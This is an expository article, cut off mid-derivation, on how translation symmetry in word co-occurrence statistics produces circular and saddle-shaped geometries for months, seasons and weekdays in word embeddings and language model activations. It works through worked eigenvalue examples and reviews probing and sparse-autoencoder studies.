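# How symmetry and structure in data explain the geometry of neural network representations

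## What does it mean to explain a representation's shape by the data?

A neural network turns each input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes by transforming them from layer to layer. Each vector is a point in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. The vector that encodes a word or an image is the network's representation of it. Representation geometry is the way these vectors are arranged relative to one another, as described by their distances, angles and overall shape. In trained networks, this geometry is often regular in ways that nobody designed.

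In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the months of the year in calendar order around a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models trained to predict the next piece of a text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used only a weighted sum to compute the latitude and longitude of cities, lakes and buildings from the internal vectors of Llama-2, another family of language models. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described ten units that detect the same curve at ten different angles in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. These models were scored on predicting the next word or naming the object in a picture, and neither score directly rewards circles, maps or angles.

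Perhaps the shapes come from regularities in the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the ring of months, the line of historical years and the map of places to one property of text. How often two months, years or places are mentioned near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in time or space. How much this explains depends on what we mean by a shape and by explaining it.

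### Vectors and their arrangement

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a table with one vector, called an embedding, for each possible token. Training sets the embeddings, and afterwards the embedding of "May" is the same in every sentence. Older word embedding models such as word2vec consist of little more than this table and learn it only from which words occur near each other. An activation is the vector a network produces at some layer as it processes a particular input, so it changes with the context. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, if the prompt makes clear which sense of "May" it contains, the arrangement of the months grows more circular from layer to layer. Gurnee and Tegmark collected activations by running each place name through the model and saving the vector at the name's last token at every layer. For *n* names,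 this gives a table for each layer with *n* rows and, in the Llama-2 models, between 4,096 and 8,192 columns.

Principal component analysis (PCA) lets us picture a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions by projecting it onto the plane that preserves the most variance. It subtracts the average vector and finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The rings of months are plots of the coordinates along the first two directions. In three dimensions the months follow a saddle-shaped curve, a circle with a faster wave on top, which Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) call a "Pringle" in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. Joining the points with a line can wrongly suggest that the positions between them are meaningful too. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*,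 fitted a closed curve through the seven average weekday activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They found evidence for seven discrete states arranged in a circle, but little sign that the stretches in between represent anything. An explanation of the shape must therefore first account for the arrangement of the points.

The Gram matrix describes such an arrangement by the inner products between all pairs of vectors, $G_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j$. It determines every distance, because $\|w_i - w_j\|^2 = G_{ii} + G_{jj} - 2G_{ij}$. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ at most by a rotation or reflection. For twelve months spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, the entry for two months *s* steps apart is $\cos(30^\circ \cdot s)$, which is 0.87 for neighbours, 0 for January and April, and −1 for January and July.

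So a geometry amounts to a table of numbers about pairs. Counts of which words occur together also form such a table, which is how the data can explain the shape. Karkada and colleagues show that in word embedding models with enough dimensions, the Gram matrix essentially reproduces the co-occurrence table, and they start their derivation of the circle from this result.

### What a linear probe shows

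Unlike PCA, a linear probe needs labels. It is a linear function, $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, that researchers fit to predict a known property, such as latitude, from a representation *h*. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probe by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and then scored it on names they had not used in the fit. A good score on those names means that the property is linearly decodable from the representation.

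The fresh names matter because twelve vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so some linear function matches any twelve labels exactly, even nonsense ones. Fitting a probe to the twelve months alone would therefore prove nothing. For larger sets, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes Hewitt and Liang's control, which fits the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and subtracts its score from the real probe's score. Linear probes tend to do well by this measure, whereas more flexible probes often get their accuracy from memorising.

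Even a probe that passes leaves open whether the network makes any use of the property. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method, and the recent survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the warning. For the geometry there is a further worry, which Gurnee and Tegmark raise against their own maps. Suppose a model merely had one on/off direction for each country. A probe could add up these directions, weight each by its country's latitude, and so place every city at the centre of its country. The map would then exist in the probe, which had extracted it from the labels, and the model would contain no map at all. (They also tested their probes on whole countries left out of the fit, for this reason.)

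### Groups, invariance and equivariance

There are twelve ways to shift every month forward, by zero to eleven months. Shifting by five and then by nine has the same effect as shifting by two, and shifting by seven undoes shifting by five. These shifts form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the combination of any two members, and the transformation that undoes each member. Mathematicians write this group as $\mathbb{Z}_{12}$. Exactly one shift takes any given month to any other, so if January is zero, each month corresponds to one shift. The order of two calendar shifts makes no difference, but order does matter in some other groups. For example, rotating a polygon and then flipping it usually gives a different result from flipping it first.

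A quantity is invariant under a group if no transformation in the group changes it. Let $M^\star(x,y)$ measure how much more or less often the words *x* and *y* occur near each other than chance predicts. This co-occurrence table is invariant under calendar shifts if

$$M^\star(g \cdot x,\; g \cdot y) = M^\star(x, y)$$

for every shift *g* and every pair of months. January would then keep company with February exactly as much as November does with December. The table has 144 entries, but under this condition only seven of them can differ, one for each separation from zero to six months. The function that assigns a value to each separation is the kernel, and this kind of symmetry, in which only the separation counts, is translation symmetry. It belongs to the statistics of a large body of text and to no sentence in it, and real text satisfies it only approximately.

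A map *f* is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way, $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$. Olah and colleagues work this out for the ten curve detectors. According to the companion article *Curve Detectors*, each one responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it, and together they span all orientations. Suppose *f* gives the list of the ten responses at some position in the image. Rotating the image about that position by a tenth of a turn then gives the same ten numbers, moved one place along the list. The sum of the ten numbers would be invariant, indicating the presence of a curve but not its angle. Here too the match is approximate. Olah and colleagues note that some families lack a member and that one unit may be wired slightly differently from the others in its family.

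Suppose the Gram matrix of the twelve month vectors stays the same when every month is replaced by the next, with December going to January. Then a single rotation or reflection *R* takes each month's vector to the next one: $R\,w_m = w_{m+1}$ for all *m*. Every explanation from symmetry relies on this step. If an invariance in the data's statistics carries over to the Gram matrix, the representation is equivariant under the same symmetry.

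### Fourier modes

The condition on *R* requires twelve applications of *R* to return each month to its starting place, and several arrangements of the months satisfy it. We can list them using Fourier modes. A Fourier mode over the months is a sine or cosine wave that completes a whole number *k* of cycles per year, $\cos(2\pi k m/12)$ or $\sin(2\pi k m/12)$ for month *m*. With *k* = 1, the cosine and sine together place the months on a ring in steps of 30 degrees. With *k* = 2, the steps are 60 degrees, so January and July share the same point. With *k* = 6, the cosine alternates between +1 and −1, which only separates odd months from even ones.

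A shift by one month rotates each ring by *k* times 30 degrees without mixing the rings. So every arrangement with a shift-invariant Gram matrix, minus its average, is a combination of these rings, each with its own radius (possibly zero). The Pringle is the *k* = 1 ring with one wave of *k* = 2 added. Storan and colleagues derive the corresponding building blocks for groups other than the calendar shifts.

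### Four candidate explainers

The radii could depend on several things, including the data, the architecture and the training objective. The data supply statistics such as the kernel. The architecture determines which functions the network can compute and which it computes easily. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same detector at every position of an image, so it has translated copies of each detector even before training. The training objective, the score that training tries to improve, determines which regularities are useful to learn. Word2vec's objective involves only pairs of nearby words, while a model that predicts the next token can benefit from a longer context.

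The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, is the least obvious candidate. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, considers models whose output depends on two matrices *U* and *V* only through their product $UV^\top$. Rotating both by the same orthogonal matrix leaves the product, and hence the score, unchanged. Gradient descent and Muon, a newer optimizer, follow the rotated path from the rotated start and reach the same product. Adam, a very common optimizer, rescales each coordinate using the squares of its own past gradients. Squaring does not commute with rotation, so Adam generally reaches a different product from the rotated start, even though the data, architecture and objective are the same in both runs.

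Attributing a shape to the data therefore means claiming that it would survive changes in the other three. There is good evidence for this claim about months, because Karkada and colleagues found similar geometry in simple word embeddings and in large language models. Results on numbers suggest that this may not generalise. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied data, architecture and optimizer one at a time. A Transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, developed similar periodic patterns in their number embeddings from the same text. Yet a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from the Transformer's embeddings but did no better than chance on the LSTM's. Fu and colleagues also showed that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, matters in models that learn arithmetic. It is best counted as part of the data, because it determines which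 items the statistics describe.

### Three strengths of claim

The phrase "the symmetry explains the shape" covers claims of very different strength.

The weakest explanation is that the symmetry permits the shape. A ring of months in calendar order is compatible with shift-invariant statistics, but so are many other arrangements. For example, if every pair of different months co-occurred equally often, the co-occurrence table would still be shift-invariant, but the months would sit at the corners of a regular simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a tetrahedron), all equally far apart and in no calendar order.

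A stronger claim is that the symmetry and one further fact together determine the shape. For the months, that fact is that the kernel falls steadily as the separation between two months grows. With twelve months, such a kernel always makes the *k* = 1 ring the widest, so the first two principal components show the months in order around a circle.

Sometimes the symmetry alone fixes the shape, so any statistics with that symmetry would produce it. In the calendar example, symmetry alone fixes some features of the ring but not the order of the months. It places all months equally far from the centre and makes the gap between January and February equal to the gap between June and July. It also gives the sine and cosine of each wave equal weight, which makes the ring round rather than oval.

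Storan and colleagues describe the geometries of months, musical chords and stars as "dictated by" the symmetry of the word statistics, but their theorems show only that the symmetry determines the waves (or their counterparts). The order and sizes of the waves depend on the kernel of the particular corpus, so the explanation needs the kernel as well as the symmetry. The theorems also assume that the learner carries the statistics over into its geometry. A derivation supports this assumption for models of the word2vec type, and for large language models the evidence is that the predictions fit. If the geometry also depends on the architecture or the optimizer, the explanation has to include that too.

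### Why a shape exists and whether the network uses it

Even a complete explanation of where a shape comes from would not explain what the network does with it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, report that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but works out "six months after August" by base-10 addition, reaching 14 and then converting it to February. Engels and colleagues, by contrast, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do compute with their circles. Karkada and colleagues treat origin and use as separate research programmes.

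The two questions need different experiments. Researchers can learn where a shape comes from by changing the text, architecture, objective or optimizer, training again, and examining the geometry. To test whether a network uses the shape, they can move an activation along the ring in the trained network and check whether the answer changes to match.

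## How does a symmetry in word statistics produce a circle?

In word embedding models like word2vec, the arrangement of the month vectors can be derived algebraically from a table of how often words appear together. Training roughly compresses this table into one vector per word. If the table has the calendar's cyclic symmetry, the vectors' coordinates are waves over the months, and the slowest sine and cosine place the months on a circle.

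### The co-occurrence table

To build the table, slide a window along a large body of text and record every pair of words that fall inside it together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of recorded pairs that consist of words *i* and *j*, and let $P_i$ be the overall share of word *i*. If words fell at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The table $M^\star$ measures how far the text departs from this:

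$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the observed and chance frequencies. $M^\star_{ij}$ depends only on the ratio $r = P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, because $M^\star_{ij} = 2(r-1)/(r+1)$. It is 0 for two words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for words that co-occur twice as often, and −0.67 for words that co-occur half as often. It is −2 for words that never co-occur, and it cannot exceed 2.

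Karkada and colleagues computed this table for the 25,000 most frequent words, using 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They counted words up to 16 positions away on each side, giving adjacent words a weight of 16 and reducing the weight by one with each further word. They report that the results depend little on these choices.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), an older measure of association, is $\log r$. It is close to $M^\star$ for ordinary pairs, since $\text{PMI} = M^\star + (M^\star)^3/12 + \dots$ has no second-order term. For example, a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance has a PMI of 0.69 and an $M^\star$ of 0.67. The two measures differ greatly for pairs that occur together far less often than chance, because PMI tends to minus infinity as $r$ approaches 0, while $M^\star$ approaches −2.

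### Why the embeddings copy the table

Word2vec trains on real pairs of words from the text and on fake pairs, whose second word it draws at random. Training pushes the inner product of the two words' vectors up when the pair is real and down when it is fake. Strictly, each word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre of the window and one for when it is a neighbour.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out in 2014 where these pushes balance. They collected all the terms of the objective that involve one particular pair. If *x* is the pair's inner product and the model sees *k* fake pairs for each real one, then the derivative with respect to *x* vanishes when $e^x = r/k$. Hence

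$$x = \text{PMI} - \log k.$$

So the product of the two sets of vectors reproduces the whole PMI table, shifted by a constant. This requires every inner product to vary independently, which in general takes about as many dimensions as there are words. Levy and Goldberg had a vocabulary of 189,533 words and trained embeddings of 100 to 1,000 dimensions. With so few dimensions, some inner products must differ from their shifted PMI values. Word2vec's objective penalises these errors more heavily on frequent pairs than on rare ones, and nobody has a general formula for the resulting compromise.

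Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, avoided the difficulty by altering the problem a little. They used one vector per word and replaced the objective by its approximation for small inner products. A real pair then costs $x^2/4 - x$ and a fake pair $x^2/4 + x$, up to a constant and an overall scale. Real pairs occur with frequency $P_{ij}$ and fake ones with frequency $P_iP_j$, so the total cost of a pair is

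$$\tfrac{1}{4}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)\,x^2 - (P_{ij} - P_iP_j)\,x.$$

This parabola has its minimum at exactly $x = M^\star_{ij}$, which is where the odd-looking denominator of $M^\star$ comes from. They also reweighted the pairs so that a miss costs the same on every one. The reweighting resembles word2vec's own practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words. If *W* is the matrix with one word vector per row, training then minimises

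$$\lVert WW^\top - M^\star \rVert^2,$$

the sum of squared differences between the Gram matrix and the table.

The best solution uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list $\phi$ with one number per word that the table, when it multiplies the list, returns unchanged except for a scale factor $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. Any symmetric table is a sum of such patterns, $M^\star_{ij} = \sum_\mu \lambda_\mu\, \phi_\mu(i)\, \phi_\mu(j)$. A model with *d* dimensions has room for *d* of them, and by a classical theorem (Eckart–Young–Mirsky) it does best to keep those with the largest eigenvalues. Provided that these eigenvalues are not negative, the embedding of word *i* is

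$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\right)$$

or any rotation of it. The square roots are there because an inner product multiplies two such coordinates, and together they give back $\lambda$. Levy and Goldberg had already tried the same square-root scaling on a PMI-based table. They found that it worked much better on semantic tasks and wrote that the theoretical reason was unclear.

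Trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the simplified model solved 65.1% of a standard set of analogies ("man is to woman as king is to what?"), compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Taking the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ directly, with no training, gave 66.3%. The same procedure applied to the PMI table gave only 8.4%, because the huge negative entries for pairs of words that rarely occur together dominate the fit. Levy and Goldberg had conjectured that word2vec beat plain factorisation on analogies because it gives frequent pairs more weight. But an unweighted factorisation of $M^\star$ comes within two points of word2vec, so the choice of table seems to have mattered more than the weights.

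### From a symmetric table to waves

The full table covers thousands of words, and the months occupy only a 12-by-12 block of it. Its leading eigenvectors have little to do with the calendar. On Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the first three correspond roughly to biography, government and geography. But if the model has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, it also reproduces the months' block, and that block alone determines the months' positions relative to one another. PCA on the months picks up only the directions in which they differ.

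Because of translation symmetry, each row of this corner is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and all circulant tables of a given size have the same eigenvectors, the Fourier modes.

The proof takes one line of trigonometry. Let there be *N* items on a cycle, let $C(s)$ be the kernel, and take a cosine wave with *k* cycles, so that $\theta = 2\pi k/N$ is its angle per step. When the table multiplies this wave, the entry for item *j* is

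$$\sum_s C(s)\cos\theta(j+s) = \cos(\theta j)\sum_s C(s)\cos(\theta s) \;-\; \sin(\theta j)\sum_s C(s)\sin(\theta s).$$

The last sum is zero, because $C(s) = C(-s)$ while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave times a number,

$$\lambda_k = \sum_s C(s)\cos(2\pi k s/N),$$

so the wave is an eigenvector and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue. The same calculation for the sine wave gives the same eigenvalue. Notice that the kernel had no influence on the waves themselves. It enters only through $\lambda_k$.

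With the square-root rule, the sine and cosine of *k* cycles put the items on a ring of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/N}$. The constant wave (*k* = 0) gives every item the same coordinate, which PCA removes when it subtracts the average. If *N* is even, the fastest wave alternates between plus and minus and has no sine partner, so it contributes a single coordinate of $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_{N/2}/N}$.

The pair of waves with the largest eigenvalue gives the first two principal components. When that pair is *k* = 1, a plot of the months on these components shows a circle in calendar order, and the faster waves add ripples in directions perpendicular to the plot. Because the sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues, PCA does not determine the circle's rotation, so whether January appears at the top or the left of a plot is arbitrary.

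### Four seasons

We can check all of this by hand with four words, the names of the seasons. Suppose the entries of $M^\star$ are 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. In terms of the ratio *r*, a season's name then appears near itself 3 times as often as it would by chance, near a neighbouring season's name 1.67 times as often, and near the opposite season's name 1.22 times as often.

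| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The formula for $\lambda_k$ gives:

- constant wave: 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2
- one cycle per year: 1 + 0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8, once for the cosine and once for the sine
- alternating wave: 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2

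The ring therefore has radius $\sqrt{2 \times 0.8/4} = 0.632$, and the alternating wave moves the seasons up or down by $\sqrt{0.2/4} = 0.224$. With the constant wave removed, the coordinates are:

| | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.632 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.632 | −0.224 |
| Summer | −0.632 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.632 | −0.224 |

Seen from above, the seasons lie in order around a circle. Winter and summer are higher than spring and autumn, so the shape is a saddle, the four-point version of the months' "Pringle".

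The inner product of a season's coordinates with themselves is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. For two neighbouring seasons it is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, and for two opposite seasons it is −0.4 + 0.05 = −0.35. Every row of the original table averages 0.55, and subtracting this from 1, 0.5 and 0.2 gives the same three values, so the three coordinates reproduce the centred table exactly.

If the kernel is instead 1, 0 and 0, different seasons appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. The table is still circulant and has the same symmetry, but all four eigenvalues equal 1. The radius becomes 0.707 and the height 0.5, so every two seasons are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and the four points form a regular tetrahedron. The seasons still go round in calendar order when viewed from one direction, but other directions show them in any other order, and PCA does not single out any of these views.

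A third kernel makes the alternating wave the largest. Let opposite seasons have 0.5 and neighbours 0.2, as might happen in a text full of Summer and Winter Olympics. The ring's eigenvalue drops to 0.5 and the alternating wave's rises to 1.1. The first principal component now separates summer and winter from spring and autumn, and the calendar circle appears only in the second and third components. For four items the rule is exact, because

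$$\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 = 2\,(C(1) - C(2)).$$

The circle leads precisely when neighbours co-occur more than opposites do.

### The size of the ripples

For real months, Karkada and colleagues use a kernel that decays exponentially with the time between them. A mention of January near April may refer to the January before, the January after, or one further off, so they add up the contributions from all of them. With the year stretched over a cycle of length 2, the kernel is

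$$C(\Delta x) = \sum_{n} e^{-|\Delta x + 2n|/\sigma},$$

where *n* runs over all whole numbers and $\sigma$ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls off. This "periodised" exponential has a simple spectrum. Let *q* be the factor by which a single exponential shrinks per step. A wave repeats itself after every full cycle, so we can unroll the cycle and sum along an endless line instead. The result is a geometric series:

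$$\lambda_k = \sum_{s=-\infty}^{\infty} q^{|s|}\cos(2\pi k s/N) = \frac{1-q^2}{1 - 2q\cos(2\pi k/N) + q^2}.$$

In the limit of many items, the radius of the ring with *k* cycles is proportional to

$$a_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2(\pi k)^2}}.$$

The amplitude shrinks as *k* grows, whatever the value of $\sigma$, so an exponential kernel always puts the plain circle in the first two principal components. When $\sigma = 1/2$, each exponential falls by a factor of *e* over three months, the *k* = 2 ring is 0.56 times as wide as the circle, and the *k* = 3 ring is 0.39 times as wide. The exact sum for twelve months gives 0.58 and 0.42, so the limit formula is fairly accurate even for twelve months.

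The ripples never disappear, because $a_2/a_1$ stays above one half however slowly the kernel decays. The exponential has a sharp peak at zero separation, which requires fast waves to build. A flat circle would require a kernel that is a constant plus a cosine with one cycle per year, which has a rounded top. When the kernel decays very fast, all the rings approach the same size and the months approach the equidistant arrangement of the tetrahedron example.

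Karkada and colleagues find that this kernel fits the month statistics of Wikipedia very well except on the main diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. They point out that adding a constant to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue by the same amount, which preserves their order. The circle therefore stays in the first two components, but the relative sizes of the rings change. If the seasons had 2 on the diagonal instead of 1, the eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2 would become 1.8 and 1.2, and the saddle would be much deeper for its width.

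### What the derivation assumes

No real text has an exactly circulant table. Suppose the entry for summer and winter were 0.4 while the entry for spring and autumn stayed at 0.2. The ring's two eigenvalues would separate into 0.6 and 0.8, and summer and winter would move in to 0.548 from the centre, while spring and autumn would stay at 0.632. The circle would become an oval, but the seasons would keep their order because the alternating wave's eigenvalue, 0.3, would still be smaller than the ring's two. In general, departures from symmetry distort the shape only slightly if they are small compared with the gaps between eigenvalues.

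The derivation also assumes the table is positive semi-definite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. A model with one vector per word produces a Gram matrix, which never has negative eigenvalues, so it cannot reproduce a table that does. The exponential kernel for the months meets this assumption because its $\lambda_k$ are all positive, but the full Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

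The effect of a negative eigenvalue depends on the model. For example, if the table for the seasons has entries of 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the alternating wave has an eigenvalue of −0.6. A model with one vector per word drops that wave and leaves a flat square. A model with separate centre and neighbour vectors can represent the wave by giving the two sets opposite signs, and the centre vectors then form a saddle of height $\sqrt{0.6/4} = 0.387$. Karkada and colleagues therefore replace each eigenvalue by its absolute value and assume the symmetry for the positive and negative parts of the table separately. They note that, as a result, their fitted kernel matches the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes.

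When each word has separate centre and neighbour vectors, the objective alone does not determine whether the centre vectors form a circle or an ellipse. Stretching all the centre vectors in one direction and shrinking the neighbour vectors to compensate leaves every inner product between the two sets unchanged. Karkada and colleagues resolve this by starting the neighbour vectors as a rotated copy of the centre vectors. Gradient descent with very small steps then keeps the two sets balanced throughout training.

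The months' corner of the table determines their shape only if the model has at least as many dimensions as the table has non-zero eigenvalues. A language with only the four season words requires four dimensions. With three, the model loses the alternating wave and the saddle flattens. With two, it keeps the constant wave and only one direction of the ring, so the seasons fall on a line. Practical embeddings always have too few dimensions, with a few hundred for tens of thousands of words. Explaining a circle in such a model requires an additional argument, which involves the many other words whose use varies with the seasons, such as "ski" and "beach".

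Finally, training has to get as far as the waves in question. In the simplified model, Karkada and colleagues show that gradient descent from small random vectors learns the eigenvectors one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. A wave whose variance starts at $s^2$ reaches about half its final variance after a time

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}.$$

With a starting variance of 0.001, the seasons' constant wave appears at time 3.5 (in the theory's units), the ring at 8.4 and the alternating wave at 26.5. A run that stops at time 15 would show the seasons as a nearly flat square, even though the data contain a saddle. This result applies to gradient descent from a small starting variance, and other optimizers may not learn the same waves.

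## Do the circles for days and months in language models fit that account?

Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months while investigating whether language models encode some concepts in a way that takes two or more dimensions at once. Two years later, Karkada and colleagues built the derivation from word statistics to explain circles like these, so a ring in calendar order doesn't test it. The derivation also predicts where a word such as "winter" will lie, what shapes the ripples will make, and what will happen to the ring when someone alters the data, and these predictions are better tests.

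### How the circles turned up

The search used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Suppose a model encodes the weekday as a point on a circle. Two dictionary vectors at right angles could reproduce every point, but both would have to be active for nearly every weekday, and training penalises each active vector. Training therefore favours many vectors spread around the circle, with a few active at a time. These vectors all lie in one plane and neighbours point in similar directions, so grouping the dictionary by angle should put them in the same cluster.

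Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by hand. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's vectors alone and plotted the principal components. Three clusters showed ordered circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and again found circles for days and months, but no other clear case.

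A cluster that fills a plane may encode several separate concepts rather than one two-dimensional concept, so they also needed a test to tell these cases apart. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts *a* and *b* that meet one of two conditions. The parts may be independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, as latitude and longitude might be. Or *b* may be zero on some inputs while *a* varies, as in a code that gives each breed of dog its own direction. The equidistant seasons of the tetrahedron example would be reducible in this second way. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent under any rotation, because knowing one always narrows the other to two values, and it doesn't meet the second condition because no straight line runs close to most of the points.

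Real point clouds meet the test only to a degree, so for each plane Engels and colleagues computed the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations, and the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band. They ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a score combining the two numbers, and the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the numbers another way, the ranks were 8th, 12th and 105th, so the test identifies the days more clearly than the months. They do not know why they found so few interpretable cases, and suggest they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters.

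In Mistral, tokens for "winter" land on the months' circle between December and January, and "weekend" lands between Saturday and Sunday. We would expect this if the circles come from word co-occurrence, since a word that often appears near "December" and "January" should get a vector near theirs. GPT-2 also has the circles but cannot do calendar arithmetic. It got 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" right, and 10 of 144 on the month version, which is about what guessing would give. GPT-2 therefore probably did not develop the circles in order to do this arithmetic.

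Others have since found the weekday ring with different methods. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replicates it using the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders of several sizes. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold*, an informal post on LessWrong, describes rings with every day in order in the activations, in the output probabilities, and most cleanly in the features of a transcoder (a sparse substitute for part of a network). Gupta and colleagues found the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and measured how regular it is. Neighbouring days in Llama are between 44.3 and 59.8 degrees apart, whereas in a regular heptagon they would all be 51.4 degrees apart. Such distortion is expected if the weekly symmetry holds only roughly in text. All three studies started from the names of the weekdays, so they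 confirm the ring but don't show how unusual it is.

### Predicted and measured months

To predict the months' shape, Karkada and colleagues estimated the kernel's decay constant $\sigma$ from the Wikipedia statistics. They used it to compute the curve and the Gram matrix that the months should have, then compared these with two kinds of measured vectors.

One kind was word embeddings, computed directly as eigenvectors of the Wikipedia table. They agree closely with the prediction, but the prediction came from the same table, so the agreement mostly reflects how well the exponential kernel fits that table.

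Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, gives a more independent check. Karkada and colleagues completed the prompt "The month of the year is" with each month in turn and recorded the activation at the last token. The months lay on a ring in order, and their Gram matrix resembled the predicted one. The value of $\sigma$ came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with Google's training run, so the match suggests that a similar kernel holds across large bodies of English text. The evidence consists of plots side by side for a single large model, and weekdays are not among the cases they plotted. (They also tried EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole sentences into vectors, but only on the names of US states.)

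Dates are a harder test than months, because 365 dates leave room for 182 rings, while twelve months leave room for only five rings and one alternating wave. Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words and computed embeddings for all 365. If each component is a wave over the year, then plotting one against another must give a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two oscillations at right angles. For example, plotting the once-a-year sine against the twice-a-year sine gives a figure of eight. The dates followed the predicted curves. Nobody had reported these figures beforehand, so they are better evidence than the ring.

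### The ring survives the loss of its own data

The previous section derived the ring from the 144 entries of the table that pair months with months. Karkada and colleagues set $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which makes $M^\star$ zero in exactly those entries. They left the rest of the 25,000-word table unchanged and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

An embedding that copied the edited table exactly would give any two months an inner product of zero, so it would not reflect their order. Instead, the months formed a circle in the right order, and their Gram matrix closely matched the unedited entries. (The paper's abstract describes the change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Editing the table removes less, because deleting the sentences would also remove some of the months' pairings with other words.) Karkada and colleagues cite a similar result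 from 2020, in which "king" and "queen" analogies survived the removal of every sentence containing both words.

The months must therefore get their order from other words. To check this, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten seasonal words in the table, again with the entries between months set to zero. The months still came out in order, but they did not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. With 100 seasonal words the reconstruction was very good, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of added words. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

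The small version of the experiment is partly circular. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by how strongly each word's affinity with the months follows a once-a-year wave, so a ring was bound to appear. The test does show that a few such words are enough to produce one, and the number words show that the test can fail. The 25,000-word experiment is the stronger result because its words were not selected this way.

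The four seasons show how the repair works. Give them the same kernel as before (1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for opposites) and call that table *K*. Now add four words with the same seasonal habits, say "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", which follow *K* both with the seasons and among themselves. Then erase the entries between seasons:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & K \\ K & K \end{pmatrix}.$$

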